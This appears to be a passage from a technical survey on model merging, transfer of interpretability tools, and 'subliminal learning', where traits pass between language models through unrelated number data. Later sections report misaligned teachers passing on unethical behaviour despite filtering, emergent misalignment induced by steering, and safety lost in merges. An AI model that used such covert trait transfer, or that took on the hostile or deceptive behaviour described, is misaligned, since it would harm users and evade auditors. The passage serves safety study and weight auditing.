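About two thirds of Share's shortfall comes from MRPC. Its score there, 68.38%, equals the proportion of matching pairs in the benchmark's development set (279 of 408), so the model probably labelled every pair a match. Share had learned only one earlier task by then, so its basis was poor. The gap narrowed with each new task, as expected if the basis becomes more complete, although the last two tasks also have far more training examples.

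Final tuning closed the gap, but it needs data from the earlier tasks, which a developer may no longer have. Theory also suggests that tuning can't remove all the error, because the error bound for Share includes a term for the part of a new task's ideal update that lies outside the frozen directions, and this term doesn't shrink with more data.

Share's reported storage is 0.29 MB, compared with 81.6 MB for six separate LoRAs. Six sets of 12,000 coefficients at four bytes each take 0.29 MB, so the figure appears to leave out the common directions. If so, the true storage saving for six tasks is smaller than reported, but it would grow with more tasks because the directions are stored only once.

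### Interpretability tools fitted to the base

An interpretability tool fitted to a base model should work on a specialist as long as the specialist's activations keep the same meaning. The tuned lens, an early example from 2023, turns each layer's activations into a guess at the next token. Lenses fitted to a base model also worked on fine-tuned versions of it.

Recent tests mostly use sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each direction stands for one concept. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared autoencoders fitted to the base version of Gemma with ones trained further on chat data. The chat model's loss was similar when its activations were replaced with those rebuilt by either kind of autoencoder.

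The same comparison also shows that a loss score can miss a weakness. The researchers used both sets of autoencoders to rebuild the direction in the chat model's activations that is linked to refusing harmful requests. The chat autoencoders' version had a cosine of 0.98 with the original, and the base autoencoders' version had 0.86. About a quarter of the base version's sum of squares therefore lies outside the original direction, compared with 4% for the chat version. A safety auditor would care about this kind of behaviour, which chat training adds or strengthens.

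How well an autoencoder transfers can also depend on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. On the instruct version, autoencoders fitted to either version worked almost equally well at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, but not at the deepest layer. Even so, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) relied on transfer, using an autoencoder with 2.1 million directions, fitted to the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, to study chats with its post-trained versions.

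Steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, transfer less completely. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained such vectors to improve mathematical reasoning, then swapped them between related models. In five swaps between a base model and its instruct or mathematics version, the borrowed vectors produced 28% to 74% of the gain that the recipient's own vectors did. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) transferred vectors that represent an instruction from post-trained models to their bases, which substantially raised accuracy in three of the base models.

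These results are consistent with the high similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning, but they could hold even if two specialists had dissimilar updates and curvature. They also come mostly from chat and instruct versions, so they are weak evidence about specialists like Qwen2.5-Math, whose weights moved much further from the base.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can acquire another's trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the standard experiment:

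1. Tell one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves owls.
2. Ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. Fine-tune a second copy, the student, on the lists and replies, without the instruction about owls.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often answers "owl". The shared starting point here is whichever model the researchers copied, which is often already an instruct model.

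Transfer depends heavily on how the student is fine-tuned. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer instead fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. After training on about 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

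Full fine-tuning can transfer a trait, but it needs orders of magnitude more data than a rank-2 LoRA does. Penalties that keep the update small strengthened transfer, so keeping a student close to its starting weights doesn't protect it from picking up the trait.

A test can also miss the trait if its system prompt differs from the one used in training. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using Qwen's default system prompt. At rank 32, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the same prompt, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. The rate before fine-tuning was 8.9%.

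### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher. A simplified version of the argument shows why. Let τ be the small change that turned the common model into the teacher, and let J contain the slope of each output with respect to each weight. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jτ. If the student trains to match them under a squared-error loss, its first step with learning rate s is

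δ = s · JᵀJτ.

The dot product of this step with the teacher's change τ is s · ‖Jτ‖², which is never negative. This holds for any input, including a list of numbers. A student with different starting weights has different slopes, so its step need not agree with τ.

*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) works out what this means for the distance between the two models. After the step, the squared distance changes by

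‖δ‖² − 2 · (δ · τ).

If τ has length 1, δ has length 0.1 and their cosine is 0.5, the squared distance between student and teacher changes by 0.01 − 0.1 = −0.09, so the student moves closer to the teacher. The argument covers small steps and doesn't guarantee that the student will show the trait.

When the student trains with a language model's usual loss, its first step depends on curvature. If the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities, JᵀJ becomes the true Fisher matrix F of the number data, measured at the common starting weights, and the first step is s · Fτ. Suppose F is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and the teacher changed both weights by 0.1. The student's first step moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second, so it copies the teacher's change in a distorted form.

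*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) found such distorted first gradients whether students learned from sampled numbers or from the teacher's full probabilities. Repeated training steps undo the distortion but also amplify sampling errors, especially along directions that the number data barely constrains. A few hundred examples were enough to recover the teacher's direction from full probabilities, but recovery from sampled numbers stayed limited unless the dataset was large. The relevant curvature is that of the number data at the common starting point, so transfer doesn't depend on the finished teacher and student having similar curvature.

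In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) computed a steering vector for each trait by averaging how the instruction to love an animal shifted the teacher's activations. When they removed this vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, almost none of the trait transferred. Fine-tuning gave the student a similar vector, and resetting the student's activations along it removed more than half of the trait.

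The vector has some effects that every model would share and others specific to one model, and the numbers mostly carry the model-specific effects. Adding OLMo 3's vectors to OLMo 3 made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers, but the vectors helped in every setting between the Instruct and Think versions of OLMo 3 7B.

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. The noise's standard deviation was 10% of each weight matrix's in Gemma 2B and 15% in Llama 3.1 8B. The trait's transfer from teacher to student became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. If the trait passed through meaningful associations, such as the one between cats and nine lives, noise should have weakened the transfer. The increase suggests that much of the transfer depends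 on accidental features of the shared weights, although it doesn't rule out other routes.

### How much does the base matter?

Subliminal learning is much stronger between copies of one model, but it can also occur between models that aren't copies. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested pairs of small models that shared only part of their history. They varied the initial random weights and the order of the pretraining data for Pythia models with 160 million weights, and the initial weights and the pretraining text for OLMo models with about a billion weights.

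The table compares the students with control students, which learned from an unbiased model's numbers. It gives the share of students that chose the target animal with a higher probability than any control did, and those students' median gain over their matched controls, in percentage points.

| What teacher and student share | Pythia: students above all controls | Pythia: median gain | OLMo: students above all controls | OLMo: median gain |
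|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data order (Pythia) or text (OLMo) only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Only about 2% to 6% of students would beat every control by chance, so some transfer occurs even when the models share neither property. But the gains are small, and the medians leave out the students that didn't beat the controls. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

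Shared initial weights helped transfer more than shared data order in Pythia, but less than shared text in OLMo. A common random start is therefore only part of what makes two models similar enough for strong transfer. The published Pythia variants that were supposed to have different initial weights actually had the same ones, a documentation error like the one Altaf found in OLMo 2, so the team had to retrain them.

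Some of the transfer between different models may come from how often the teacher uses each number. In Pythia, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with independent random draws that matched only these frequencies. The draws still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer, against 5% to 36% in OLMo. If frequency carries part of the signal, a student needs only to react to the same numbers in a similar way, but such reactions can vary a lot. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed models' favourite animals without a teacher by excluding chosen random numbers from the training loss. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between training runs of one recipe with different random seeds.

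In on-policy distillation, another common form of distillation, the student writes the text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for copies of the same model here, and preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs.

The teacher's probabilities can include the animal's name even when the text doesn't. In a test where the loss used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from those tokens sharply reduced transfer between copies of one model, and removed almost all transfer from the 160-million-weight Pythia to a larger model. Distilling from a model with a different base therefore avoids most of the risk when the student trains on filtered number data, but not when it trains on full probabilities.

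### Misaligned specialists and merged models

The transferred trait can also be harmful. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that students trained on number sequences written by misaligned teachers gave unethical and dangerous answers more often, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations, such as 666 and 911.

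Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also make it misbehave much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. The standard example is a model that learns to write insecure code and then becomes hostile or deceptive in ordinary conversation. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares the activations of a base model and a narrowly fine-tuned copy on the same prompts. Adding the difference to the base model's activations produced broad misalignment without changing its weights, so the base model could already turn this difference into bad behaviour.

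This doesn't show that separately trained misaligned specialists change their weights in the same way. Altaf's fine-tunes on different kinds of text had cosines close to zero, so a shared harmful direction would probably be easier to find in the activations, or on the output side of the updates, than in the signed cosine.

Merging could spread a harmful trait or dilute a safe one. When Wang and colleagues merged Llama 3.2 3B specialists, safety fell sharply because safe behaviour was lost, rather than because one unsafe model corrupted the rest. Mahdavinia and colleagues didn't include a safety test among their eight benchmarks, so we can't tell from their scores whether the best merge is also safe.

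Plain averaging would dilute a harmful change found in only one specialist, though what remains may still affect behaviour. If all the specialists learned from data written by the same biased teacher, their updates could share a harmful component that averaging would not dilute.

An auditor may be able to look for such a trait in the weights before merging. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) computed directions for individual words from the base model and compared them with a student's LoRA update. The comparison identified the trait the student had acquired and did not require access to the student's training data. The method relies on the base model's word directions keeping their meaning in the student, which is the same property that lets the trait pass between the models.
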